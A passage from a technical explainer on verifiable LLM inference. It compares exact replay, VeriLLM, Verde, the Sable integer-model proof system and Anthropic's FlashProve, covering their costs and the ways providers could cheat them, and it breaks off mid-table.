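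The one exception was software in which many threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. This affected some compressed models. Qwen3-8B gave varying results with one kernel for its compressed format and identical results with another.

According to Cankaya, an exact replay therefore needs five records besides the prompt, the output and the sampling settings: the chip model, the exact weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the service is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list, including the state of the prompt cache and the order of requests, and describes these records as necessary but not sufficient to guarantee an exact match.

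The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on a CPU. For one attention layer of Qwen3-4B with a 4,000-token input, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program does not yet cover chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models.

Replaying a random sample is enough to catch a provider that cheats regularly. Each extra reply checked raises the chance of detection, just as each extra try raises a provider's chance of success in grinding. If one record in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,200 replies gives a 96% chance of detection. The sample size needed depends on how often the provider cheats, not on how much traffic it has. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, running continuously, could do the checking.

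Recording the batch size leaves the provider some freedom that fixed kernels would remove. Because changing the batch size occasionally changes a token, a provider could try several sizes, keep the one that produces the token it prefers when two are nearly tied, and record that size truthfully. This is a weak form of grinding that affects only a small share of tokens, but an exact replay would not detect it.

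Exact replay can also lose the speed advantage of checking an output in a single pass. Xin and colleagues explain that the attention step groups its additions differently when a model reads 100 tokens and then generates 50 than when it reads all 150 at once. With ordinary kernels, the verifier therefore has to repeat the provider's steps one at a time. Detent's kernels remove this difference, and a training program that recomputed whole replies in one pass matched every probability bit for bit.

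*EigenAI* (2026) reports exact replay in a service built for it. Two separate H100 machines ran 1,000 prompts for a total of 10,000 runs, and a hash of the prompt, logits and tokens matched every time. An A100 and an H100 produced logits that differed by about one part in ten million, so EigenAI groups its verifiers by chip type.

Exact replay is thus realistic when the provider and the verifier agree on a setup and the provider keeps records. It suits an auditor with a contract better than a customer comparing ten hosts of the same open model, each with its own chips and software. Karvonen and colleagues expect such comparisons to still need statistics, because no single setup is the right one.

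### Who replays

Replay depends on someone who has the weights, suitable hardware and a reason to check honestly. Customers can replay an open model's outputs themselves, and a small random sample is enough to find a systematic fault. If the model is closed, only the provider or an auditor it trusts with the weights can replay its outputs.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network in which GPU owners who don't know each other check each other's work. Each owner puts down a deposit and serves part of a model. For every request, a public random function assigns one machine to generate the reply and several others to verify it. Both jobs use the same program interface, so a machine cannot easily tell whether it is generating or verifying.

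The verifiers are the weak point of such a network. Most replies are honest, so a verifier could skip the work, vote "correct" every time and collect its fee. VeriLLM guards against this in three steps:

1. Each verifier replays its part of the model in one pass and publishes a commitment to the resulting activations, in the form of a Merkle root.
2. Once the commitments are fixed, a challenge seed selects which values the verifier has to reveal.
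3. A program on a blockchain checks that these values match the commitment and are close to the provider's. A verifier whose values are too far off loses its deposit.

A verifier that got a fraction α of its values wrong would pass n random checks with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ. With α at 5%, 90 checks bring this below 1%. A verifier that had skipped the work would have to guess the values it reveals.

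The comparison allows for differences between machines. In one test, the verifier and the provider used different hardware, an Apple M4 chip and an NVIDIA RTX 5090. Of 3,584 activations in a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,240 matched exactly. When the provider used a quantized copy of the model, only 29 did.

Wang and colleagues estimate that a check takes about 1% of the computing time of inference, which looks too low for many requests. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of prompt and reply, which gives 80% for one of their own test cases, a 512-token prompt with a 128-token reply. If a single pass is three to five times as fast as generation, checking a long reply would take a fifth to a third as much computing time as producing it.

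A VeriLLM committee can, by chance, contain mostly dishonest machines. If a third of a large network is dishonest, a committee of three has a dishonest majority about 26% of the time. A provider whose reply the committee rejects can therefore ask a larger committee to vote again. If the provider wins, the verifiers who voted against it lose their deposits. Otherwise, the provider pays for the extra round. Wang and colleagues argue that one extra round is enough as long as most machines in the network are honest.

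This dispute rule helps a provider that the committee wrongly rejects. It doesn't help if a dishonest committee accepts a bad reply, since the provider has no reason to complain. For that case, VeriLLM lets any one honest verifier submit a zero-knowledge proof that the reply is wrong. This protection depends on the verifier being able to produce the proof, and Wang and colleagues themselves call such proofs impractical for models of this kind because they require several orders of magnitude more computation than inference.

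Refereed delegation needs only one honest party and no such proof. Several servers run the same computation, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. *Verde* (2025) adapts the idea to neural networks. If two servers return different replies, the referee first finds the step where they diverge. It could do this by asking for their commitments at the halfway point, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 steps. Within the step it finds, the referee looks for the first operation, such as one matrix multiplication, on which the servers disagree. It then performs that operation itself to see which server was wrong.

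An honest server wins every such dispute, so only one server needs to be honest. If all the servers collude, they return the same wrong reply and no dispute arises.

Honest servers must also produce bit-for-bit identical results, or the referee will find a difference where nobody cheated. Verde therefore includes a library of operations that give identical results on different hardware. Because two servers do all the work, the total computation is at least twice that of running the model once, and Verde keeps it below ten times that amount.

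Every server in Verde and every group of verifiers in VeriLLM needs a copy of the weights, or of the part it handles. This is not a problem for open models, but a company that sells access to a closed model is unlikely to share its weights with outsiders.

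## Exact proof of every token: Sable

Sable, which Solberg published in November 2026, produces cryptographic proofs for open models with about 30 billion parameters. The provider does the extra work once, and anyone can then check the result on an ordinary processor without the weights. A replay, by contrast, needs the weights, a suitable machine and someone who will do the rerun honestly.

### The claim

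A Sable proof shows that the committed integer model produces exactly the claimed tokens and then stops, when run on the given prompt with the given decoding policy and the sampling seed derived from the client's nonce.

The stopping rule requires that no token before the last is a stop token, and that the last token either is a stop token or brings the output to the policy's maximum length. Suppose a model answers "The plan is safe only if the valve stays shut." Each token depends only on the text before it, so the tokens in "The plan is safe" are all ones the model would produce. Without a stopping rule in the claim, the provider could cut the answer there and prove the shorter text. With the rule, the check fails, because "safe" is not a stop token and the output is shorter than the maximum. A provider could still sign the shortened reply in an AEX receipt.

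The prompt in the claim is everything the model read. The client tokenizes the text itself, and the provider must disclose any system prompt it added. If the provider withholds one, its proof is for a different prompt and fails the client's check, so Sable does not allow secret prompts. Text that the provider inserts later, such as a search result, also counts as input. The proof does not show where that text came from, so the client has to check its origin separately.

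The verifier also needs a digest of the model's other constants, such as its lookup tables. Solberg warns that the verifier must not get this digest or the weight commitment from the provider, because the provider could then substitute its own tables. For an open model, anyone can compute both from the published weights and the public conversion program.

### From floating point to integers

A proof needs a function with exactly one correct output. Floating-point inference isn't one, because its rounding depends on the order of the additions. Cankaya's proposed records fix that order for one setup, but a proof would then have to follow every addition in that order and round after each one.

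Sable avoids this by replacing the model with an integer model. Suppose three weights are 0.50, −0.23 and 0.11, and their inputs are 3, 5 and 2. Multiplying the weights by 128 and rounding gives 64, −29 and 14. The sum 64·3 − 29·5 + 14·2 is 75 whatever order a chip adds the terms in, and dividing by 128 at the end gives 0.586. The exact answer is 0.57, but the error is the same on every machine.

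For its matrix products, Sable converts each weight to a whole number from −127 to 127. The weights in a column share a power of two as their scale, which the model applies once, after the sum. For functions that do not reduce to sums and products, such as the exponential that turns scores into probabilities, the model looks up the answer in a table that lists one whole number for each possible input.

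Solberg's conversion program takes under four minutes on one GPU to convert Qwen2.5-32B, the main test model, and two runs gave bit-identical results. The program uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can round a rare tie differently on other hardware. A single changed weight changes the commitment, so a mismatch at this stage does not necessarily indicate fraud.

### Arithmetic that wraps around

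Proof systems calculate with remainders. Sable works modulo the prime

$$p = 2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1 = 2{,}130{,}706{,}433$$

which means that it keeps only what is left after dividing by p. Mathematicians call this set of remainders, with its addition and multiplication, a finite field. A small p makes the proof faster to produce, because every value fits in one 32-bit machine word.

Different integers can have the same remainder, so a check modulo a prime can accept a wrong answer. For example, 12 × 9 = 108 leaves remainder 7 when divided by 101, so a check of "12 × 9 = c" modulo 101 would accept c = 7. The check is safe if the verifier also knows that both sides are less than 101. In Sable, "no wrap-around" means that every equation comes with such bounds, so an equation that holds modulo p also holds for ordinary integers.

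Some sums in a language model can reach a large fraction of p. A single matrix product can add 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers, for a total of up to 528 million, a quarter of p. The attention weights, which set how much each earlier token matters, can add up to half of p for a context of a million tokens.

Solberg gives an example of what goes wrong without a bound. One step of the model takes a sum of squares and scales it by a power of two until it falls between 16,384 and 65,535. For a sum of 130,050, an honest prover divides by 4 and gets 32,512. But multiplying by 16,384 gives 2,130,739,200, which is 32,767 modulo p and also in the permitted range, so a cheating prover could claim to have done that instead. Sable prevents this by checking that only sums below 65,536 are scaled up.

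These gaps are easy to miss. During development, a randomized search found incorrect values that would have passed a similar rounding step, and Solberg added the missing bound. The proofs that no equation wraps and that each step has only one valid answer are on paper, and Solberg lists a machine-checked version as future work.

### The sumcheck protocol

Most of the work in a language model is adding up long lists of products. The sumcheck protocol, by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, lets a prover convince a verifier that a long sum is correct while the verifier does very little adding.

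Take the function

$$g(a,b) = a + 2ab$$

and suppose the prover claims that its sum over all bits a and b is 4. The verifier could easily confirm this, since the four values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 0, g(1,0) = 1 and g(1,1) = 3. In the protocol, it does not compute them.

1. The prover adds up over b and leaves a open, writing X in its place: g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + 3X. It sends 4X.
2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 0 and 4, and confirms that they add up to 4. It then picks a random challenge, say 5. Since 4·5 = 20, the prover now has to show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 20.
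3. The prover sends g(5,X) = 5 + 10X.
4. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 5 and 15, and confirms that they add up to 20. It picks another challenge, say 3, which gives 5 + 10·3 = 35.
5. The verifier computes g(5,3) = 5 + 2·5·3 = 35 itself. The values match, so it accepts.

If the prover falsely claims that the sum is 5, its first message has to be a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 5X. The true line is 4X, and the two meet only at 0. At the challenge 5, the false line gives 25 instead of 20, so the prover's next line must have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 25, such as 5 + 15X. At the challenge 3, this line gives 50. The verifier computes g(5,3) = 35 and rejects.

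Two different lines cross at most once, so a false claim survives a round only if the verifier picks the crossing point. With challenges modulo p, the chance of this happening in either of the two rounds is at most 2/p, about one in a billion. That is too high when a prover can retry repeatedly on its own computer, so Sable draws these challenges from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

The saving grows with the number of variables. A sum over 40 bits has about a trillion terms, but the verifier handles only 40 short messages and computes one value of g at the end. Proving takes only a constant factor more work than computing the sum, according to an introduction from ZKProof (2020). Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that the fastest proof systems use sumcheck to reduce the work in the prover's two main jobs, committing to data and proving that the data is well-formed.

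### Matrix products

Sumcheck works on functions of bits, so a model's tables of numbers must be expressed in that form. Any list whose length is a power of two matches exactly one polynomial in the bits of the position, with no variable squared or raised to a higher power. For the list 0, 0, 1, 3, with position bits a and b, that polynomial is a + 2ab. If two lists differ anywhere, their polynomials differ at nearly every point, so a verifier can test a whole list by checking one value at a random point.

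Suppose a layer multiplies its input A by the weights B to get C. The verifier has a claimed value of C's polynomial at a random point (r, s). That value has to satisfy

$$C(r,s) = \sum_k A(r,k)\,B(k,s)$$

where k runs over the shared dimension of the two matrices. Sumcheck reduces this to one value of A and one value of B. The prover does not have to commit to the raw sums in C, which saves a great deal of work.

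The prover can use the commitment to the weights to prove the value of B. The input A came from earlier in the model, so its value becomes the next claim to prove. The proof runs backward this way from the output tokens to the prompt, which the verifier already knows.

### Lookup tables

Between the matrix products, the model rounds, limits and transforms numbers in ways that a short equation cannot express. Sable handles these steps with one table of 2²⁶ rows, about 67 million. Some rows pair an input of the exponential with its output. Others list the numbers in a permitted range, so looking up a value there proves it is within that range. The no-wrap-around rule relies on these range checks.

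The prover then has to show that every value it looked up is really in the table. Say the lookups are 2, 2 and 5. The method, called LogUp, turns each lookup into a fraction and compares the total with the table's rows, counting how often each row occurs:

$$\frac{1}{Z-2} + \frac{1}{Z-2} + \frac{1}{Z-5} = \frac{2}{Z-2} + \frac{1}{Z-5}$$

The prover commits to its lookups and counts before it learns the random value Z. If it had looked up 7, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 7) with no matching term on the right, so the two sides would be equal at only a few values of Z. The prover uses more sumchecks to prove that it added the fractions correctly.

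Wrap-around is a risk in this step too. If the prover used the forbidden 7 exactly p times, the fractions would add up to p/(Z − 7), which is zero modulo p, and the forgery would go undetected. A proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, which is enough for a prover to do this. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, about half of p, and counts each group separately.

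The prover also uses table lookups and comparisons to prove the choice of each output token. At temperature 0, it shows that no token has a higher logit than the one in the output. At temperature 1, the three-token example with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0 gives "No" a weight of 4,096, "Yes" 2,484 and "Maybe" 554, for a total of 7,134. Multiplying a draw of 0.80 by that total gives 5,707. "Yes" covers the numbers from 4,096 to 6,579, so the prover shows that 5,707 is in that interval. The verifier computes the draw itself from the seed.

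### Opening the commitment

The steps so far end in claims about single values of the polynomials for committed lists, including the weights. The weights alone are about 33 gigabytes, so the prover cannot send the lists. It needs a commitment that lets it prove one value of a list's polynomial without sending the list.

Sable first stretches each list to twice its length with an error-correcting code. Changing even one entry in a list then changes at least half of the positions in the stretched list. The prover puts the stretched lists into Merkle trees and publishes the top hashes. To prove the claimed values, it combines the lists using random coefficients, repeatedly folds the result in half until 32 numbers are left, and sends those numbers. The verifier opens 153 random positions in the trees to check that the folding started from the committed lists and was done correctly.

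The prover makes two passes over the model. In the first, it runs the model forward over the prompt and the finished reply, as in a replay, and commits to the intermediate values it needs. It learns the challenges only after committing, then produces the proof in a second pass from the last layer to the first. The intermediate values for a long request take up several terabytes, so Sable recomputes them layer by layer instead of storing them.

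### From a conversation to a single proof

The challenges 5 and 3 in the sumcheck example are useful only because the prover did not know them in advance. A client that checks a proof a year later cannot pick the challenges, because the prover has already finished.

The Fiat–Shamir method, devised by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir in 1986, derives each challenge from a hash. The prover hashes the claim and its first message, 4X, to get the first challenge. It then hashes everything so far, including its second message, to get the second challenge. If the prover changes a message to suit a challenge, the hash changes, and so does the challenge. The verifier can recompute every hash, so the whole exchange becomes one file that anyone can check. A 4,096-token proof contains about half a million challenges, and the 153 positions come from the same chain of hashes. The challenges and positions serve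 a different purpose from the sampling seed, which determines which tokens the model picks.

Hashing lets a dishonest prover grind, meaning it can privately try many versions of a message. The soundness error, the largest probability that a false claim passes the check, therefore has to be tiny for each attempt. Sable's is about 2⁻¹⁰³, so even a prover that computed 10²⁴ hashes would have only about one chance in 13 million of passing a false claim. Part of this margin comes from a puzzle that takes the prover about a billion hashes to solve before it learns which positions to open. Without the puzzle, the error would be about 2⁻⁷³ per attempt.

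These figures assume the hash function is perfectly random, as is usual for proofs of this type. Solberg uses an original argument for the step of the analysis on folding lists of different lengths together, because no published theorem covers that exact combination. Solberg estimates the error of that step at less than 2⁻¹⁵⁸, so a moderate mistake there would not affect the total. In tests on a small model, Solberg corrupted each message of a proof in turn, and the verifier rejected every altered version.

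### What a proof costs

Solberg measured Sable on a single NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 GB of memory, using all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B.

| Request | Proving time | Compared with inference | Cost | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 50 times | 6.4 cents | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| Four sequences of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 45 times | 4.4 cents per sequence | 239.0 MiB | 27 s |
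| 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 41 times | 28 cents | 345.7 MiB | 40 s |

The costs assume a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. The checking times are for one processor core without a GPU. The long sequence takes longer than the four short ones because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones in its sequence, so the same number of tokens requires four times as many comparisons.

The ratio of proving time to inference time depends on how many of the tokens are output. In these tests, the model read a long prompt and wrote only 16 tokens. Reading is fast because the model processes many tokens at once, but Solberg's serving program takes 37 milliseconds to write each token when it handles one request at a time. The proof takes about as long for a written token as for a read one. If 1,000 of the 4,096 tokens were output, inference would take nearly 40 seconds and the proof still about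 92. Servers normally write many replies at once, which lowers their time per token and raises the ratio again. Solberg puts the ratio for the short request at about 90 when the comparison is with a tuned 8-bit version of the model in SGLang.

The proof is 135 MiB, largely because the verifier has to see every committed column at each of the 153 positions, which takes up 76 MiB. Solberg calls it an auditor's proof because it is too large to return with every chat reply. Solberg plans a second, much smaller proof that the verifier would have accepted the first, but has built only the part that proves hash computations.

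Memory also limits the length of sequence that Sable can prove. A 4,096-token proof needs 37 GiB of GPU memory and about 100 GiB of host memory. Proofs for a 32,768-token sequence ran out of GPU memory, and many current models accept longer prompts.

Two newer models behave differently. Qwen3-32B, which has more attention heads, takes 122 seconds for 4,096 tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 8 of its 128 experts for each token, so it does about a tenth of the arithmetic its size suggests. It still takes 85 seconds because the prover has to commit to all 30.5 billion weights and handle the attention step in full.

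### Earlier systems and DeepProve

In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, which proved 2,048 tokens of a model with 13 billion parameters in about 13 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Like Sable, zkLLM combined sumcheck for the matrix arithmetic with lookups for the non-linear steps. Its proofs are under 200 kB and hide the weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls zkLLM a milestone because it took proofs beyond the scale of image-recognition networks.

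Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Part of the speedup comes from Solberg's GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores as an A100 and runs them faster. The two systems also prove different things. zkLLM does more work to keep the weights secret, but it approximates the non-linear functions, and its proof doesn't determine every rounding in the model that the provider serves.

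*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, then proved inference for a much smaller model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Solberg reports that the proof takes about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor.

The claim closest to Sable's comes from *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), which proves all the tokens a model generates for a prompt. Like Sable, DeepProve certifies the finished text without repeating the token-by-token generation inside the proof. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds, compared with 19 for Sable. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss in accuracy.

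Sable's main advantage over DeepProve is scale, since Qwen2.5-32B is about 260 times the size of GPT-2. Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first efficient system to verify complete inference. They describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to components such as softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. Their description of zkLLM conflicts with the other accounts, in which it proves inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

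### What the integer model loses

A provider that uses Sable has to serve the integer model. If it served the original model and tried to prove the reply afterwards, the claim would be false as soon as the two models differed on a token.

Such differences are common. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Given the same preceding text, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Two common 8-bit formats agreed with the original at 95.5% and 93.9%.

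Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text (lower is better), rose from 5.15 to 5.58, or 8.3%. The 8-bit formats raised it by 0.7% and 1.6%. Performance fell less on question sets. The table gives the results for all three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Same greedy token | Rise in perplexity | MMLU, original and integer | GSM8K, original and integer |
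|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

A benchmark score can hide a change in behavior. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step, thinking-aloud style, compared with 92 for the original. Solberg attributes most of the integer version's drop in score to this change, because answers in that style were correct less often.

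To find the source of the lost accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg made individual steps more precise. Storing the attention step's queries and keys (the numbers it uses to match tokens with one another) in 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the perplexity gap. Making the softmax or the other non-linear function more exact made almost no difference. The 12-bit change would exceed the current bounds that prevent wrap-around, and Solberg estimates that a version within those bounds would add 30% to proving time at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384. For the Qwen3 models, dividing the available precision better between queries and keys closed a quarter to a half of the gap with no extra overhead, so further gains may be possible with little overhead.

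The integer model is also slower when serving many requests at once. For a single request, it generated 27.5 tokens per second, slightly more than an 8-bit floating-point version in SGLang. With 32 requests at once, it reached 79% of the 8-bit version's speed and took 39 seconds instead of 15 to produce the first token for the whole batch.

The proof establishes nothing about the original floating-point model, whose weights do not appear in the claim. The only evidence that the integer model behaves like the original comes from ordinary tests such as these. Anyone who has tested only the original would have to test the integer model too before applying those results to a proven reply.

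An honest provider has to refuse an input that pushes a number outside its allowed range, but such inputs appear to be very rare. Solberg found none in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 adversarial sequences. Someone who knows the weights could still search for such an input.

### Why the weights have to be public

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof opens every column of the weights at 153 random places, and the commitment stays the same across proofs, so the openings accumulate.

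The error-correcting code makes the leak worse. Just as two points determine a line, any 8 million symbols of a stretched column determine all of its roughly 8 million original values. The stretched column has about 16 million symbols, so a client needs half of them. Each of the 153 places holds four symbols, and after T proofs the client has seen a fraction

$$1 - e^{-153\,T/2^{22}}$$

of them on average. This reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs. From then on, the client can recover the weights by solving linear equations. A single GPU would need about 20 days to produce that many proofs of 4,096 tokens.

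The proofs also reveal some of the model's intermediate values, which can expose a client's text. When one proof covers four sequences, the verifier needs all four prompts and replies. A provider therefore cannot save money by putting different clients' requests into the same proof, unless a single auditor is allowed to see them all.

If the weights are public, leaking them does no harm, but a verifier with a suitable GPU can also simply rerun the model and compare the tokens exactly, because the integer model gives the same output on any machine. Solberg's serving program processes the 4,096-token request in 1.86 seconds, while checking the proof takes 19 seconds on a processor core. The proof is more useful to a verifier that has no such GPU or doesn't want to download and store the model, and to a court or regulator settling a dispute years later.

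To support a closed model, Sable would need to hide the weights and also prove that they are within range. Its bounds against wrap-around assume that each committed weight is between −127 and 127, but the proof does not check this. For an open model, the verifier confirms it by recomputing the commitment. The owner of a closed model could commit to larger weights and break the bounds, so Solberg suggests a one-time range proof for each release. Solberg has not built that proof or a commitment that hides the weights, which is the approach Anthropic takes in FlashProve.

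## Proof with secret weights: FlashProve

FlashProve is a prototype that proves which model wrote a reply without revealing the model's weights, as a company selling access to a closed model would need. Anthropic published it on November 2, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), though PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) dates the company's blog post to November 3. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that makes cryptographic proof systems. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the team released a program that produces proofs, two programs that check them, machine-checked proofs about the protocol, and a specification.

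Cryptographers call this kind of proof a zkSNARK. According to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026), an honest proof must pass, nobody must be able to forge one, the proof must reveal nothing beyond the claim, and checking it must take little work compared with the computation it covers. FlashProve and Sable both prove statements about an integer model, but FlashProve has to keep the weights secret however many proofs a client collects.

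### A fingerprint that hides the weights

The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which serves as the model's fingerprint. Sable's commitment would not work for a closed model, because its proofs gradually reveal the weights. With a hiding commitment, the provider prevents this by mixing random numbers in with the weights before applying the error-correcting code.

Suppose the secret is a single weight, w = 42, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The provider picks a random number, a = 17, and computes

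$$f(j) = w + a\,j \bmod 101$$

for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gives 59, 76, 93 and so on. It puts these values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. If a proof opens the value at j = 2, the verifier learns that w + 2a leaves remainder 76. Every weight from 0 to 100 is still possible, because each one fits exactly one choice of a. But if a later proof opens the value at j = 3, the verifier can subtract 76 from 93 to get a = 17, and then w = 76 − 34 = 42.

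With a second random number b and the formula w + aj + bj², the secret would stay hidden after two openings but not after three. Each random number allows one safe opening. A real list holds many weights and many random numbers, but the same limit applies.

Song shows that every hash-based commitment of this type eventually stops hiding the weights if public proofs keep opening the same stored list. Once a client has seen as many entries as there are weights and random numbers combined, it can solve for all of them. Adding fresh randomness to each proof does not help, because the verifier still has to read entries of the old list.

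This is why a FlashProve commitment can be used for only a limited number of batches. Solberg gives the maximum as 688,127, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. After that, the provider has to commit again, which takes about 39 minutes for the model Anthropic tested. The limit protects the provider's weights, and exceeding it would not make false claims any easier to prove.

At the speed Anthropic measured, one GPU would take nearly five years to use up a commitment. A thousand GPUs sharing a commitment would use it up in less than two days, and they would have to keep a common count of its use. Its replacement would contain new random numbers, so an outsider could not tell from the two fingerprints that the weights are the same. An evaluator who tested the model under the old fingerprint would need further evidence that the new one covers the same model.

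### What zero knowledge adds

Hiding the committed list does not by itself keep the weights secret, because a proof contains other numbers that depend on them. In a sumcheck, for example, every message from the prover is a sum over secret values, so each one gives the client another equation in those values. A zero-knowledge proof disguises these numbers too, usually by adding random values that cancel out in the verifier's checks.

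Cryptographers define the property through an imaginary forger who has no weights but knows every challenge in advance. In the sumcheck example for Sable, a prover who knew that the challenge would be 0 could get a false line accepted, because the false and true lines meet at 0. The forger can therefore produce convincing proofs of anything. If genuine proofs look just like the forger's, they cannot contain information about the weights, because the forger never had them. The Fiat–Shamir method prevents a real prover from knowing the challenges in advance.

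Zero knowledge covers only the contents of the proof. FlashProve doesn't hide the architecture, such as the number and size of the layers. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes to produce could leak information about the weights, and Infobae reports that the current version doesn't address this. According to Song, the design doesn't support hidden prompts or hidden reasoning either, so a provider would have to show the verifier everything the model read. Many commercial services keep both secret.

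### Who vouches for the fingerprint

Anyone can inspect the model behind a commitment when its weights are public, but when they are secret, a valid proof establishes much less than it may seem to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that a verifier in such a system accepts whenever some set of weights fits the commitment and makes the declared architecture produce the output. Those weights don't have to be those of a good model, or even a large one.

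A provider could declare an architecture with 400 billion parameters, set most of them to zero, and arrange the rest to behave like a much smaller model. Its commitment and proofs would be valid, and it could skip the multiplications by zero when serving customers. Song describes this attack, in which zeroed or specially structured "ghost weights" shrink the computation.

The client therefore needs a reason to believe that the fingerprint belongs to the model it wants. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the commitment has to come from a trusted party, not from the service under test. If that service is a reseller, the developer can be the trusted party, just as it can supply the trusted key for AEX receipts. If the developer runs the service itself, its own fingerprint only stops it from changing models without publishing a new fingerprint.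 Someone else, such as an evaluator with access to the weights, would have to confirm which model the fingerprint belongs to.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400.7 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only about 16 billion of those parameters. The test used a 4-bit version of the weights that a third party had released, converted to integer arithmetic. Because the weights are public, the test measured the system's performance but had no secret to protect.

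| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU, in batches of 24 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof size for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof on a processor | 17 seconds with 24 threads, 21 seconds with one |
| Time to commit to the weights | About 39 minutes |
| Size of the commitment a client downloads | 6.5 MB |

At 110 tokens per second, a request takes a little over 9 seconds of GPU time. But if the batch finishes together, its proofs arrive after nearly four minutes, so a client in a live conversation would usually read the reply long before being able to check it.

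Anthropic compared this with vLLM running the same model in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. Help Net Security reports that proving took about 72 times as much time per GPU across the runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Both figures compare proving with reading a prompt. If generating a token takes three to five times as long as reading one, the ratio Karvonen and colleagues give, the overhead for generated text would be roughly 14 to 31 times.

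Even so, FlashProve is much faster than the earlier work Anthropic cites. By Anthropic's account, a system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, more than 5,000 times as long, though the hardware may have differed. A company called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but has not published its code.

Solberg, who promotes a rival system, concedes that FlashProve is well ahead on this kind of model. Per token and active parameter, it is 6 to 11 times faster than Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its proofs are 6 to 27 times smaller, even though they also hide the weights. But FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of prompt and reply together, roughly two pages of text, while Sable has proved 16,384. FlashProve also works only for mixture-of-experts models, and the prover needs 260 to 290 GB of ordinary memory in addition to the GPU's.

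### Which tokens a proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token. It shows that the claimed token is the integer model's highest-scoring next token after a given window of 1,024 tokens. The window is an input, so the proof does not show who wrote it.

As with activation fingerprints, a provider could write "The plan is safe" by hand, let the real model add the next word, and still have a valid proof. Covering every token of a 200-token reply under this policy would require 200 proofs, totaling almost 4 GB of data and taking about half an hour of GPU time.

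Anthropic also offers a policy that checks every token of a stored reply in a single proof. The team measured no difference in speed, as expected, since the proof has to cover the model's work on the whole window either way. This policy accepts tokens that fall short of the top score, within limits the user sets, so its test is looser than requiring the highest-scoring token.

How much this proves depends on the limits. In the earlier example, the logits for "No", "Yes" and "Maybe" were 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0, and the default policy accepts only "No". A looser policy that accepts any token within 0.6 of the top score would also accept "Yes", so a provider that prefers that answer could write it. If a reply has twenty positions with two acceptable tokens each, about a million different texts would pass.

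A sampling seed would determine which acceptable token is correct, as it does in Sable and Token-DiFR, but FlashProve doesn't use one. Solberg says that it does not check sampling, and according to Infobae's summary of Anthropic's report, the proof assumes deterministic decoding and may not cover randomly sampled replies. (Song describes the system as covering "greedy or fixed-seed decoding", which doesn't fit Solberg's account.) In this example, an honest provider that samples at temperature 1 would write "Yes" 35% of the time and fail the default check each time. Strict greedy decoding does at least prevent a provider from trying seeds until one gives the output it wants, since each prompt has only one correct reply.

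The stopping rule is also missing from the claim, so a reply that the provider cuts short passes as a shorter reply.

| | FlashProve, default | FlashProve, every token | Sable |
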